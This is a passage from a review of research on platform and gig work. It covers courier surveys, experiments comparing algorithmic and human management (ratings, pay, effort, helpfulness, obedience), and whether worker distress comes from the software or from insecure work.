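The best figures on the first come from Finland. Kervola, Hyvönen and colleagues (2024), in *Flexibility and freedom suit me better*, analyzed a survey of couriers for Wolt, a food delivery company, from April 2021. Of the 1,539 who answered, 56% wanted to be self-employed and 25% wanted to be employees. The rest didn't mind or weren't sure. Those who preferred self-employment mostly mentioned freedom, and many wanted to be entrepreneurs or their own boss. The table leaves out people without a preference:

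| Couriers | Preferred self-employment |
|---|---|
| In the job for up to 3 months | 58% |
| In the job for 25 months or more | 78% |
| Earned up to a quarter of their income from Wolt | 65% |
| Earned more than three-quarters of their income from Wolt | 75% |
| Could not get other work | 57% |
| Chose to work as a courier | 72% |

The result for income surprised the researchers, who would have expected the couriers who depended most on Wolt to want the security of employment. They suggest that these couriers had learned to make a living from the work, and that orders were plentiful during the pandemic. A courier may also want to be self-employed just to keep the right to refuse orders, without feeling like an entrepreneur.

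Workers seem more likely to describe themselves by a score when clients choose them from a list, or when they play Cameron's relational game. Newcomers to Upwork have no ratings to identify with, so they probably take time to start describing themselves this way. Workers who depend on a platform have more reason to watch their score, but they may watch it out of fear without thinking it reflects who they are. Skilled workers can describe themselves by their skills instead. A translator on Upwork described himself by his fluency in three languages and thought that skills so hard to acquire deserved fair pay.

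The typical ride-hailing driver stays for less than six months, according to Cameron and colleagues. Kougiannou distinguishes "casual giggers", who want extra income, from gig-dependent workers, who rely on platforms for most of what they earn. Gig-dependent workers can also see the work as temporary, as the Central Asian driver did, who depended on it completely but planned to leave. Seeing the job as temporary may make it easier to comply with a rating system without taking the rating personally.

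Immigrants make up about 45% of US platform workers, according to an estimate that Cameron and colleagues cite. They don't all describe themselves in the same way. One driver from Southeast Asia saw himself as living the American Dream. He earned more than he had as a night-time gas station attendant and a catering waiter, and was helping to support two children in college. In Finland, some couriers wanted to be employees for reasons related to work and residence permits. The Finnish survey didn't record nationality, so it can't show whether immigrants' preferences differed from other couriers'.

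### Does satisfaction show that the job is good?

Workers know their alternatives better than researchers do. Cameron's drivers could compare ride-hailing with the warehouses, factories and gas stations where they might otherwise work. In Finland, which has good support for unemployed people, most Wolt couriers still preferred self-employment. Among those who couldn't find other work, most who had a preference also preferred it. Kervola and colleagues also mention that platform workers in Spain protested against a government that wanted to make them employees. Anyone who thinks these workers are mistaken needs to show what they have overlooked.

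The Finnish couriers also had more freedom than many others. They could start work at any time without booking a shift, and they could refuse orders without a penalty. Wolt's chief executive said couriers turned down 50–60% of orders. Pay was transparent, and human support staff helped with problems. The Glovo couriers in Florence, who competed for time slots under a ranking system, might well have answered differently. So the survey is better evidence that couriers value real control over their work than that they like platform work in general.

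Wolt commissioned the survey, although an independent research firm wrote the questions and collected the answers. A bigger problem is that a survey of current couriers misses those who have left. Suppose that 58 of 100 new couriers prefer self-employment and 42 would rather be employees. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second still work there two years later, about 78% of those who remain will prefer self-employment, even if nobody has changed their mind. Departures alone would then be enough to produce the difference between new and experienced couriers in the table. The researchers accept that departures probably strengthen the pattern.

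The critics' best argument is that workers can be satisfied because they haven't yet encountered the worst parts of the job. The driver who told Cameron that he and the company were "partners" later lost access to the app temporarily after a dubious customer complaint. When she interviewed him again, he said he "had finally realized what type of situation he was in". He left soon after the company let him back. His earlier satisfaction was probably sincere, but Cameron could infer little from it about how the company would treat him in a dispute. Similarly, drivers may not learn about gaps in their insurance until they have an accident.

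Low pay can be hard to notice too. Cameron and colleagues cite a study in which nearly one in seven American platform workers earned less than the federal minimum wage. A driver who sees his fares on the app, but not the cost of fuel and wear on his car, might not know he is one of them. So satisfaction is better evidence about what workers experience on every shift, such as being able to stop when they like, than about drawbacks that are rare, delayed or hard to calculate.

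It is harder to show that platforms create the satisfaction. Estimates of annual turnover among ride-hailing drivers range from 40% to 70%, which is surprisingly high if small choices make drivers so enthusiastic. Perhaps a company needs each driver to be enthusiastic for only a few months, as long as new drivers keep arriving. Minotakis doubts that the kind of consent Burawoy described keeps people working under algorithmic management, and emphasizes surveillance and opaque decisions instead. If Minotakis is right, drivers may work hard whether or not they are satisfied.

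Even if a platform's design makes workers happier, they aren't necessarily wrong to be happy, since a considerate boss also makes people like their jobs. It matters more whether they would still be satisfied if they knew more about the work and the alternatives. The Finnish survey came close to testing this. Couriers answered before and after reading a description of self-employment and employment, and support for self-employment rose from 56% to 68%.

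But the description presented employees as earning less per delivery and per hour, which may be untrue when orders are scarce, and omitted their guaranteed minimum wage. Kervola and colleagues therefore put more weight on the first answers. A fairer test would be to show couriers their own hourly earnings after costs next to an employed courier's wages, sick pay and holiday pay, and ask which they preferred.

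## What do experiments show about people managed by algorithms?

In some experiments, people managed by software rather than a person help others less or put less effort into their work. They may also take a low rating less personally, and so accept lower pay without feeling mistreated. Some results conflict, partly because researchers have used very different tasks and kinds of software. Most of the sessions lasted less than an hour.

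### Changing only the manager

An experiment can keep the task and pay rules the same for everyone and randomly assign people to a human manager or to software, which a survey of couriers cannot do.

It is hard to isolate the effect of replacing a human manager with software. If software gives lower ratings than a person would, workers are reacting to the rating as well as to its source. Some researchers avoid this by changing only what they tell people about who made a rule or will judge their work. Others let the software make real decisions, which is closer to a workplace but makes the cause of any difference less certain. These experiments also replace a boss with software, so they don't reproduce a system like Uber's, in which customers give the scores and drivers can lose their work if their average is too low.

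### Less advice for other workers

*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether being managed by software makes people less willing to help each other without being asked by a manager, as couriers do when they fix each other's punctures. The paper's five studies, all preregistered, included 3,153 people in total.

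*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), an article for the Technical University of Munich, describes a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics and an experiment that followed. In the survey, workers with algorithmic managers were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the organization, job satisfaction, gender and income.

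In one experiment, researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write slogans for a German van-rental company's social media campaigns. An algorithm guided and evaluated one randomly chosen group, and a person did the same for the other. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone for advice that would help others write good slogans. The workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality. Their own slogans were not significantly worse, so a company that looked only at the slogans would have missed this drop in helpfulness.

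Granulo and colleagues found that people under algorithmic management are more likely to objectify others, and that this makes them less willing to help. A worker whom software treats as a source of output may start to see co-workers the same way.

The slogan experiment could also have a simpler explanation. People who write for an algorithm may have less advice to pass on because they have little idea what it rewards, while people who write for a human judge can draw on what they know about people's tastes. But this wouldn't explain why the logistics workers were less willing to help colleagues in general.

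It also fits poorly with another of the studies, in which people read about a workplace rather than working. Some read about a human manager working alone and others about one using an algorithm. The algorithm reduced people's desire to help when the manager was evaluating performance, but not when the manager was scheduling and planning work. These findings give little reason to worry about software that only draws up the rota. But they suggest that the effect can occur even when a human manager makes the evaluation, if the manager relies on an algorithm. In the logistics survey, the effect was weaker where workers had regular contact with one another, a possible remedy that a later section discusses.

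### Lower pay without resentment

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. The 382 workers already played the game and used their own accounts. Each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe while a figure representing the manager watched.

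Before starting, workers rated themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced. After each round, the manager rated them on the same scale and paid a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents. The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four managers. The first was another participant who had done especially well in training. The second was a similar participant who also saw an AI's recommendation. The third was the same AI on its own, following rules about how quickly a worker progressed toward the pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI, trained on people's judgments of gameplay videos.

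| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Video-trained AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than the human managers did, but its workers thought their evaluations were just as fair, and the researchers could not detect any loss of motivation. The video-trained AI paid about 60% less, and its workers thought their evaluations were less fair and were less motivated.

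Dong and colleagues explain the first result by how workers reacted to unexpected ratings. Under a human manager, workers who were rated lower than they had rated themselves thought the rating much less fair than did workers whose two ratings matched, while those who were rated higher thought it fairer. Under the rule-based AI, these differences were less than half as large.

Suppose a player who considers herself advanced is rated "intermediate" and loses 30 cents. She may suspect a human rater of carelessness or dislike, but if a program chose the rating, she has nobody to be offended by. Workers who thought one round's rating was fair tended to be more motivated in the next, so a player who doesn't feel wronged is likely to keep trying.

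The results for people whose human managers had AI advice support this account, because these people's sense of fairness again seemed to depend heavily on the rating. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out somewhat weaker reactions in this group too.

The ratings in the table suggest another reason why workers under the rule-based AI stayed calm. It rated workers as beginners, which cost them the whole bonus, half as often as human managers did. It saved money by almost never rating anyone as advanced. Before starting, 61% of workers had rated themselves intermediate, so the AI usually gave them the rating they expected. It was not detectably more likely than a human to rate workers below their own estimate, but it was much less likely to rate them above it. Much of the difference in pay therefore came from withholding bonuses that workers hadn't expected, which they had little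 reason to resent.

The video-trained AI rated nearly half its workers as beginners. Both groups saw the same message, "Your manager is an AI program", so the message can't explain why only the video-trained AI's workers felt less fairly treated. The cause could be their lower ratings or something about how the AI arrived at them. The two AIs' effects on motivation may also have differed less than the headline result suggests. The estimated loss of motivation under the rule-based AI was about half that under the video-trained AI, and too small to distinguish from zero with this many workers.

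No worker in this experiment had their pay cut. Each had only one manager and didn't know what the others paid, whereas a courier whose fees fall by 40% can compare them with last month's. The stakes were also low, because everyone received $7.80 for taking part. Over three rounds, workers earned about $8.34 on average under the rule-based AI and $8.67 under a human, a difference of 4%. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation", in which people don't protest because software seems impartial. The experiment gives some reason to expect that workers will protest less against low ratings when software assigns them, but it can't show that they would put up with losing 40% of their income.

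### When workers doubt the judge

An employer gains little from workers staying calm if those workers don't believe the software can recognize good work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would judge how effective the message was, and others that an AI would. Some volunteers in each group could earn up to a dollar depending on their score, and ten dollars more if their message was among the 20 best. The researchers timed the writing without telling the volunteers.

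Across all the volunteers, expecting an AI judge made little difference to how long they wrote. Those without a bonus wrote for about five minutes and spent seven seconds less when they expected an AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with a bonus spent about 23 seconds less, though the evidence for this was weak. As planned in advance, the researchers also compared volunteers who cared more about the cause with those who cared less, as measured by how strongly they wanted the government to prioritize food shortages. Expecting an AI reduced writing time by 36 to 40 seconds, or 11–14%, among the less committed half and had no detectable effect among the more committed half.

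"Less committed" is relative, since everyone had volunteered and the cutoff was 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. A monetary bonus made people write for longer, but the less committed still wrote less for an AI than for a human.

Volunteers considered the AI less fair and less transparent than human judges, and above all less able to identify effective messages. The committed volunteers agreed, but they wrote just as much for the AI as for human judges. Perhaps they wanted to help the food bank whoever read their message, while the others had less reason to try if the judge might not recognize a good one. Abel and colleagues regard doubt about the AI's ability to identify effective messages as the main mechanism, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the lost writing time, and most of the loss remains unexplained.

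The researchers also tried to reassure some of the unpaid volunteers by telling them, truthfully, that the AI would consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable a message was. These volunteers came to believe that emotional language and anecdotes would help their score, but they didn't think the AI was any fairer or better at judging, and they didn't write for longer. People who often used AI had a higher opinion of its judgment, but they didn't work harder for it either.

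A week later, 1,331 of the volunteers returned, learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and could write a campaign slogan for no extra pay. Among those who had not been eligible for a bonus, people the AI had scored below the median spent about 20% less time on the slogan than people human judges had scored below it. The estimate is imprecise, and the researchers found no significant difference among people who had scored above the median. If the result is right, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that criticism from software hurts less. Perhaps people who don't trust a judge are less upset by its criticism but also see less point in trying again.

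### Targets and trust

In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) studied 244 workers, nearly all of them students in Vienna, each paired with another participant as manager. Workers had 90 seconds to move sliders to the exact middle of a line, and both they and the manager earned money for each one. In each of five rounds, the worker might have to complete at least 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, or earn nothing. In some pairs the manager decided whether to impose this minimum. In others an algorithm decided at random, and the workers knew that an algorithm was deciding but not that its choice was random.

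Workers under a human manager placed about two more sliders when they faced a minimum than when they didn't, but the minimum made no difference under the algorithm. This might suggest that people try harder for a human boss. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling describe a laboratory experiment by Strobel in which people did choose to put in more effort when a human manager, rather than an automated process, had set the bonus target.

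But in Vienna, workers who faced a minimum did equally well whether a human manager or the algorithm had imposed it, and workers did about as well when the algorithm imposed no minimum. The lowest scores came from workers whose human manager had decided not to impose one, perhaps because they took the decision as permission to relax. Human managers also chose when to impose the minimum, so this part of the comparison wasn't randomized.

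After the last round, each worker received 100 points, worth half a euro, and could send some or all of them to the manager. The researchers tripled whatever the worker sent, and the manager then decided how much to give back. A worker who expected nothing back had no financial reason to send anything, so sending points was a sign of trust.

Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, but it made no detectable difference whether a manager or the algorithm had imposed it. According to the paper's abstract, control by a human reduced this trust, but in the detailed results the source of control seemed to matter only in an exploratory analysis of 79 men, who were less trusting after control by a human. Only 23 of the 240 workers analyzed sent nothing, so these findings depend on very few people. If the findings are right, workers also lost trust in managers who had no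 say in the algorithm's decisions.

Workers' reported motivation differed more clearly. They rated it 3.4 on a five-point scale when a human manager set a minimum, compared with 4.0 when there was no minimum. A minimum set by the algorithm made almost no difference, which resembles the muted reaction in Minecraft. Yet workers given a minimum by a human manager completed more sliders, despite reporting less motivation. Dong and colleagues also measured motivation by asking people about it, so their result may not show how hard people would have worked.

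### Bad orders and good advice

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, based on four experiments with 1,701 participants. Weaker reactions to software could therefore be useful when an order is bad. The researchers' explanation is that people see less of a mind in an AI supervisor, and so presumably give its instructions less weight. The effect depended on people's age and on how readily they tend to comply.

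No direct replication seems to have appeared, but other researchers have tested closely related questions. In *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people also follow an AI less than a human when it recommends a good deed. In one of their six experiments, participants imagined working for a company that organized environmental volunteering at weekends and said how many hours a year they would give. A supervisor, either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300", then recommended 416 hours. On average, participants moved their own figure two-thirds of the way toward the manager's recommendation but only a third of the way toward the algorithm's.

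That difference was only just statistically significant, but a second experiment, about walking for charity, gave a similar result. Xu and colleagues think people worry less about what an AI supervisor will think of them. Lanz's participants may have resisted for a similar reason, and not because they particularly objected to wrongdoing. If so, a company that replaced its supervisors with software might find it harder to get employees to take part in either fraud or charity.

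People do follow some instructions from an AI, however. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans each started with 20 coins worth ten cents apiece and lost one every second. They could press a button at any time to keep the rest, but the rule was to wait for a sign to change, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. The rule had no purpose, and nobody enforced it. When participants believed that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when they believed another participant had.

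Obeying this rule harmed only the person who obeyed it, so the experiment didn't test whether people would do something wrong. The human who chose the rule also had no authority over the others. The experiment therefore suggests that people come to a task with a habit of following rules, whoever makes them, but not that they would obey an AI as readily as their own boss.

Advice can work differently from orders. In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice that encouraged dishonesty increased dishonest behavior by about 15%, and telling people whether an AI or a human had written it made no difference. Perhaps people tempted to cheat will accept an excuse from anyone, whereas an order needs some authority behind it. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the experiment's main results computationally, which checks the analysis but not whether new participants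 would behave the same way.

### Why the results conflict

The results probably differ partly because the tasks did. Minecraft players could see how close they were to a pickaxe, and whether a slider is in the middle is a matter of fact. A fundraising message is judged by taste, which the volunteers doubted an AI had. This may be why expecting an AI judge reduced some people's effort in the writing experiment, while the rule-based AI in Minecraft didn't noticeably reduce motivation.

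The slogans for the van-rental company seem to contradict this, because they were creative work and didn't get significantly worse. But the researchers measured the slogans' quality, which may reveal little about effort. In the food bank experiment, people who wrote for 162 seconds longer scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher on average, so the slogan writers could have tried less hard without it showing in their work.

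Workers also compare software with the human manager they would otherwise have. Dong and colleagues cite other studies in which AI management increased productivity when workers valued its consistency, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. For example, someone whose last supervisor disliked his accent may prefer a program that only counts deliveries. The food bank volunteers already expected fairness from human judges, scoring them 7.5 out of 10 on it before receiving any rating, so an AI could easily disappoint them.

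How harshly an AI rates people can matter more than either of these. Minecraft players tolerated an AI that gave most of them the rating they expected, but not one that called half of them beginners. An experiment with only one AI, or with an AI that never gives a rating, can't detect this effect. Two studies of "AI management" may therefore reach opposite conclusions only because one used a more lenient AI.

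Many participants were also reacting to an AI they had not yet encountered. Xu's participants imagined the AI, and the food bank volunteers wrote their messages before receiving a rating. Dong and colleagues argue that the idea of AI can put people off more than experiencing it does. The food bank follow-up partly supports this. Before the ratings, unpaid volunteers scored the AI's ability to identify effective messages 1.1 points out of ten lower than that of human judges. A week later, after one real rating, the gap was 0.6 points.

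Some of that change occurred because volunteers had also become less impressed with the human judges. The gap in perceived fairness narrowed only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.67. So people may learn fairly quickly that software is competent but still think it is an unfair way to judge them.

### What an hour can't show

The Minecraft and slider sessions each lasted about 40 minutes. Three attempts at a pickaxe can't show whether resentment of low ratings builds up over months or people get used to them. In the slider experiment, facing a minimum didn't make workers report more stress, but the most they could lose was the pay for 90 seconds of work. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three reviews of research on electronic monitoring at work, which found that monitoring didn't consistently improve performance but did affect stress.

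The Minecraft workers also couldn't talk to one another. If they had, some would have learned that players with human managers were getting 50 cents for similar work. Deliveroo riders compared complaints before some of them went on strike. People who react mildly to a rating may react more strongly after talking to someone who got a better one.

The experiments can't show a change in norms either. The slogan writers gave less advice on one occasion to people they had probably never met. They may still have believed that workers ought to help each other, and thought less of anyone who refused. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people come to identify with a score or value it for its own sake, because most participants received only one to three ratings and had no lasting record to protect.

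To study norms, researchers would need teams that work together for months. They could randomly choose which teams software evaluates, then watch whether experienced members still help newcomers and whether anyone objects when they don't. At the end they could bring back human evaluation. If members who had stopped helping immediately started again, they would probably have only been adapting to the software. If they still didn't help, and people who joined after the change learned to behave the same way, the norm itself would have changed.

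## Is the algorithm the cause, or insecure work?

Software scores gig workers, but many of them are also poor, uninsured, new to the country and easy to replace. Any of these could make someone anxious or lonely, or change how they see themselves. The evidence suggests that ratings most affect people who need the income that depends on them, although a few reactions, such as guessing at a secret formula, can't happen without the software. The effects of the algorithm and of insecure work are hard to separate because the workers who depend most on an app tend to have the fewest alternatives.

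### Trouble before the app

Two life stories in van Doorn (2024), *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, begin with insecure work for ordinary employers. Tish, a cleaner in New York, worked for a company that paid $9 an hour and soon went out of business. Her next boss paid $10 off the books and cheated her out of nearly $700 in wages. Pablo, who moved to Berlin from Gran Canaria, had lost every job he'd held in restaurants, bars and hotels. He struggled with German, couldn't properly support his children and felt like a failure.

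Neither of them needed an algorithm to be anxious or to think badly of themselves. Nor does a cleaner who finds clients through cards in shop windows. One complaint passed between neighbors could cost her a week's income, so she may redo a job for free. She works alone in other people's homes, and if she has just arrived in the city, she is probably lonely. She may call herself a businesswoman because it sounds better than casual labor, or tell herself the job is temporary.

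According to *A Price Too High*, a 2024 study of delivery workers in New York, gig workers come disproportionately from minority, immigrant and low-income groups, so comparing them with everyone else can't show what ratings do. Better comparisons hold either the app or the workers' security constant while the other differs.

### The same app, a different need for money

For *Dependence and precarity in the platform economy* (2020), Schor, Attwood-Charles and colleagues interviewed 112 people, nearly all in the Boston area, who earned money through seven platforms. They sorted these workers by platform dependence, meaning how much each needed the platform's income to live. A quarter lived wholly or mainly on it, 42% partly relied on it, and a third treated it as extra money.

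| Platform | Extra money | Partly dependent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Postmates and Favor (delivery) | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| TaskRabbit | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Airbnb and Turo (renting out homes and cars) | 22 | 16 | 0 |

The contrast is clearest among the delivery couriers. Chris, a student who worked when the pay was high, ignored the company's rules about insulated bags on short trips. He didn't worry about his rating, which was 4.9, and joked that he was an "awful worker". Tamara, who also worked in a school and whose husband was a plumber, refused to leave her car after dark and made customers come down for their food, against company policy.

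Couriers who lived on the income accepted nearly every request. Charles, who had a criminal record and found it hard to get steady work, was delivering a lunch when another driver hit him from behind. He complained of whiplash but still delivered the order on time, and won $100 for excellent customer service.

Schor and colleagues argue that platforms attract workers with very different finances because they let people choose their hours and ask little about their other commitments. The need for money disciplines workers who have no other income. Workers with another job can be choosy, partly because that job provides a steady wage and sometimes benefits. The researchers conclude that platforms are "free-riding" on conventional employers, whose wages and benefits help keep many gig workers satisfied. In a later article, *Dependence and Heterogeneity in the Platform Labour Force* (2021), Schor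 adds that fear of losing the work strengthens technological control, which affects people with other jobs, pensions or family incomes less.

The table shows why the platforms shouldn't be compared with one another. Most of the drivers were dependent and none of the Airbnb hosts were, but hosts also have property to rent out and do much less work. Among couriers, who did the same job, the comparison is between ten people at one end and seven at the other. Dependent couriers also work more hours, so they encounter more bad customers and more of the software's decisions. And Chris may have been relaxed because he had a 4.9 rating. Even so, if the app alone caused the fear, Tamara probably wouldn't risk bad ratings so freely. Rahman's freelancers also reacted differently to the same secret score depending on how much they needed the income.

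### When circumstances change

Van Doorn accepts that dependence matters but objects to treating it as a fixed trait. The research behind the two life stories included 151 interviews with couriers and cleaners in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York between 2018 and early 2020. Most of these workers depended on platforms, but their level of dependence changed with illness, divorce, welfare rules and platform policies.

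When Pablo joined Deliveroo, it employed him for up to 22 hours a week. His wife's health insurance covered him, welfare payments topped up his wages, and he made friends with other riders. Then he saw freelancers earning more and became one, at €5 a delivery. He now had to buy his own insurance, and once his earnings passed a certain level he lost his welfare payments. He bought a scooter, worked as many hours as he could and had several accidents. He accepted nearly every order because he believed that Deliveroo sent fewer to riders who refused them, which Deliveroo denied.

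Yet he called it his best job in Germany and said the hours on the road were like therapy. When he lost his account after an argument at a restaurant, he lost much more than income.

Tish joined Handy, a cleaning platform, at $15 an hour, the most she had ever earned. Good ratings and enough jobs each month soon raised her pay to $22. She worked so much that she became ill, and when she returned two months later, her pay was back at $15. Later a client missed an appointment with her, and Handy fined her $50 for failing to appear. When her grandmother fell ill and Tish canceled several jobs, Handy charged her $10 to $40 for each, so she had to take more work to cover the fees.

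Many low-paid workers lose income when they or a relative get sick. Handy's tiers and fees also lowered Tish's pay and put her in debt. She could have absorbed those costs if she had a salary elsewhere, and on a platform without tiers she would have lost only her pay for the weeks she missed. When Handy finally closed her account, she also lost the record of almost 700 jobs, which she would have liked to show future clients. She lost it because Handy controlled her data, and having more money would not have prevented that.

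Van Doorn chose these two stories for their detail, so they can't show how often such things happen. In both, the platform's rules and the worker's finances changed around the same time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

Workers' backgrounds also affect how they see app work. For *A tale of two platforms*, Mommadova (2025) interviewed 27 drivers who delivered parcels for Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app. Drivers from middle-class backgrounds saw the work as a casual way to make quick money, while those from working-class backgrounds saw it as a real job and expected stability. People who grew up with less money probably also need the income more, so the difference may partly reflect how much the drivers depended on it. Either way, the app alone doesn't explain how these drivers saw their work.

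In an ethnography of food delivery, Bonifacio likewise compared two groups of couriers with unequal resources on the same platforms. One group developed a reactive way of working and the other a strategic one. The strategic couriers mostly used their advantages to optimize their own work, in ways the platforms partly expected and tolerated, and did less to resist control.

### Employees with a scanner

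Similar software manages warehouse workers, but they have employment contracts, so they allow a different comparison. According to the review essay *Algorithmic Management*, most research outside platforms is about warehouses. Human managers in warehouses still encourage and discipline workers, often when the software prompts them to.

The essay describes research by Krzywdzinski and colleagues on wearable devices that standardize tasks. In labor-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices left them fewer decisions to make, and employers cut staff. Where workers had more power, the same standardization made their work less intense. These short-term results are about workload, not how workers saw themselves, but they are good evidence that a technology's effects depend on whether workers can negotiate over it.

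An employment contract doesn't guarantee that power. The Amazon warehouse workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed worried about their scan rates because they could lose their jobs for falling short. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees within a firm, have influenced how some employers use such software, but the essay reports that they can be powerless where unions are weak. Workers' fear of a score seems to depend less on whether they are officially employees than on how easily the company can dismiss them for a low one.

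*What is known about the health of location-based...* (Matilla-Santander, Lundh and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on platform workers, includes a rare comparison of employees and self-employed riders who do the same food delivery work for platforms in Milan. The comparison found no difference in how likely they were to report injuries, muscle and joint pain or fatigue. This doesn't prove that contracts make no difference. Both groups carry heavy backpacks through the same traffic, so a contract might do more to reduce their fear of losing the work than to prevent injuries and pain.

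### A platform that doesn't punish

The Wolt case is nearly the reverse of the warehouse comparison. Wolt's couriers were self-employed, like workers on many stricter platforms, but its software was less strict. For *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022), one of the researchers spent six months as a courier and talked to other couriers. Wolt imposed no penalties or pay cuts, and human staff helped when something went wrong. Kusk and Bossen call this "lenient algorithmic management", in contrast to harsher systems at Uber and Instacart. The couriers were positive about their work.

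Insecure work doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Wolt's couriers would then have sounded more like workers on those platforms. In the Finnish survey described earlier, couriers who depended heavily on Wolt were especially likely to prefer self-employment, which also counts against that explanation. Perhaps depending on a platform is less frightening when it doesn't punish people for refusing orders, though couriers who disliked the arrangement may already have left.

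Pay can be insecure even when the software is lenient. In Notes from Below's *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen*, a courier describes earning 200 kroner in four hours on a Friday night, or about £6 an hour before tax. Lenient software doesn't end suspicion either. Wolt says it assigns orders only by location and vehicle, without any ranking or rating, but couriers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch for its article *Wolt* did not believe this. AlgorithmWatch couldn't check the claim. If Wolt's claim is true, workers can suspect a hidden ranking that doesn't exist when software assigns orders in a way they can't see.

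Szabó (2025) found that Wolt also treats its own couriers differently, leaving the management of migrant couriers in Budapest to outside fleet companies that control them more tightly. Comparing Wolt with Uber therefore means comparing different workers and countries as well as different software. In *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work*, Griesbach, Reich and colleagues (2019) studied a single industry, interviewing 55 workers and surveying 955. They found that food delivery platforms all used algorithmic management but differed in how far they restricted workers' freedom over their schedules and activities.

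### What surveys can separate

Canadian surveys give the strongest statistical support to the dependence argument. In *Dependency and Hardship in the Gig Economy*, Glavin and Schieman (2022) used two nationally representative samples and found that workers who depended on platforms were more distressed than wage workers, the traditional self-employed, or people who used platforms as a second source of income. Financial strain explained about half of the dependent workers' higher distress, while working conditions explained little. Strain also strengthened the link between dependence and distress.

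The software may still be harmful. If a low rating reduces someone's orders and she can't pay the rent, the rating helped cause the financial strain that a survey will record. Adjusting for strain would then remove part of the algorithm's effect. In a study that Matilla-Santander and colleagues review, couriers in Helsinki found performance badges stressful because the badges affected their access to better shifts, and so their income.

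Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, tried to allow for nonlinear effects in a survey of 464 Indian workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. They asked whether supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, improve performance and wellbeing by making workers feel that they and the platform have lasting obligations to each other. They also checked whether this changes with how tightly workers feel the software controls them.

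The analysis used double machine learning, which first predicts each worker's answers from characteristics such as age, education and platform. It then estimates how the unexplained parts of those answers are related, without assuming that the relationship is a straight line. The estimated benefit for performance was 0.088 among the quarter of workers who reported the least control, 0.041 among the middle half and 0.092 among the quarter who reported the most. The estimated benefit for wellbeing varied little across these groups.

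Arunkumar and colleagues call the low point a "murky middle", where software restricts workers without making the rules clear, and argue that strict control works better when it is transparent. But their questionnaire mainly measured how strong the control was, not how clear, so workers under the strictest control may have understood it no better than anyone else.

The steady result for wellbeing is also easy to misread. Suppose workers under loose control rate their wellbeing at 4 out of 5, those under strict control rate it at 3, and good training adds half a point for both. The benefit of training is the same, but wellbeing is still a full point lower under strict control. The study estimated something like the half-point benefit, not the full-point difference. It also recorded whether people worked full-time, but not how much they needed the money.

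*Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* (Zha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 389 Chinese food couriers. Those who reported more algorithmic management were more likely to see it as a challenge they could benefit from, and also more likely to see it as a threat. The first view was associated with higher wellbeing and the second with lower. Resilient couriers were more likely to see a challenge, but resilience didn't significantly protect them from feeling threatened. The link to both views isn't surprising, because the measure of algorithmic management combined training and guidance with tracking, evaluation and pay, and a courier can welcome directions to a restaurant but dislike being tracked on the way.

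Like the Indian study, this one relies on workers' own descriptions. An already anxious worker may notice more monitoring than a calmer colleague on the same app, so the survey could show a link between monitoring and anxiety even if the monitoring had no effect.

Research on platform workers' health has similar gaps. Matilla-Santander and colleagues found 40 studies published by the end of 2024. Only six used representative samples, and 24 had no comparison group. Of the purely quantitative studies, only the British one by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, followed people over time. Most of the evidence concerns low pay or working conditions such as traffic, long hours and difficult customers. Only one study of purely online workers looked at practices such as ratings or automated matching, and none tested how extensive data collection affects workers' health.

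Several of the studies link algorithmic management to stress, often because workers said so in interviews. Only Glavin and Schieman's study found no link. Matilla-Santander and colleagues think this is probably because it mixed online workers with drivers and couriers, groups whose experiences differ. They may be right, but the study is one of the few with representative samples and a comparison group, so it deserves more weight than most of the others. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to compare app couriers with couriers who do the same job for a human dispatcher.

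### What each cause explains

Insecurity alone can explain worry about pay and rent, and probably much of platform workers' general distress. It may also explain why some people call the work a real job and others a casual gig. Its role in loneliness is less clear. In the Canadian surveys by Glavin and colleagues, financial strain accounted for only part of platform workers' loneliness, but some of the rest could come from working alone, as couriers for ordinary firms also do.

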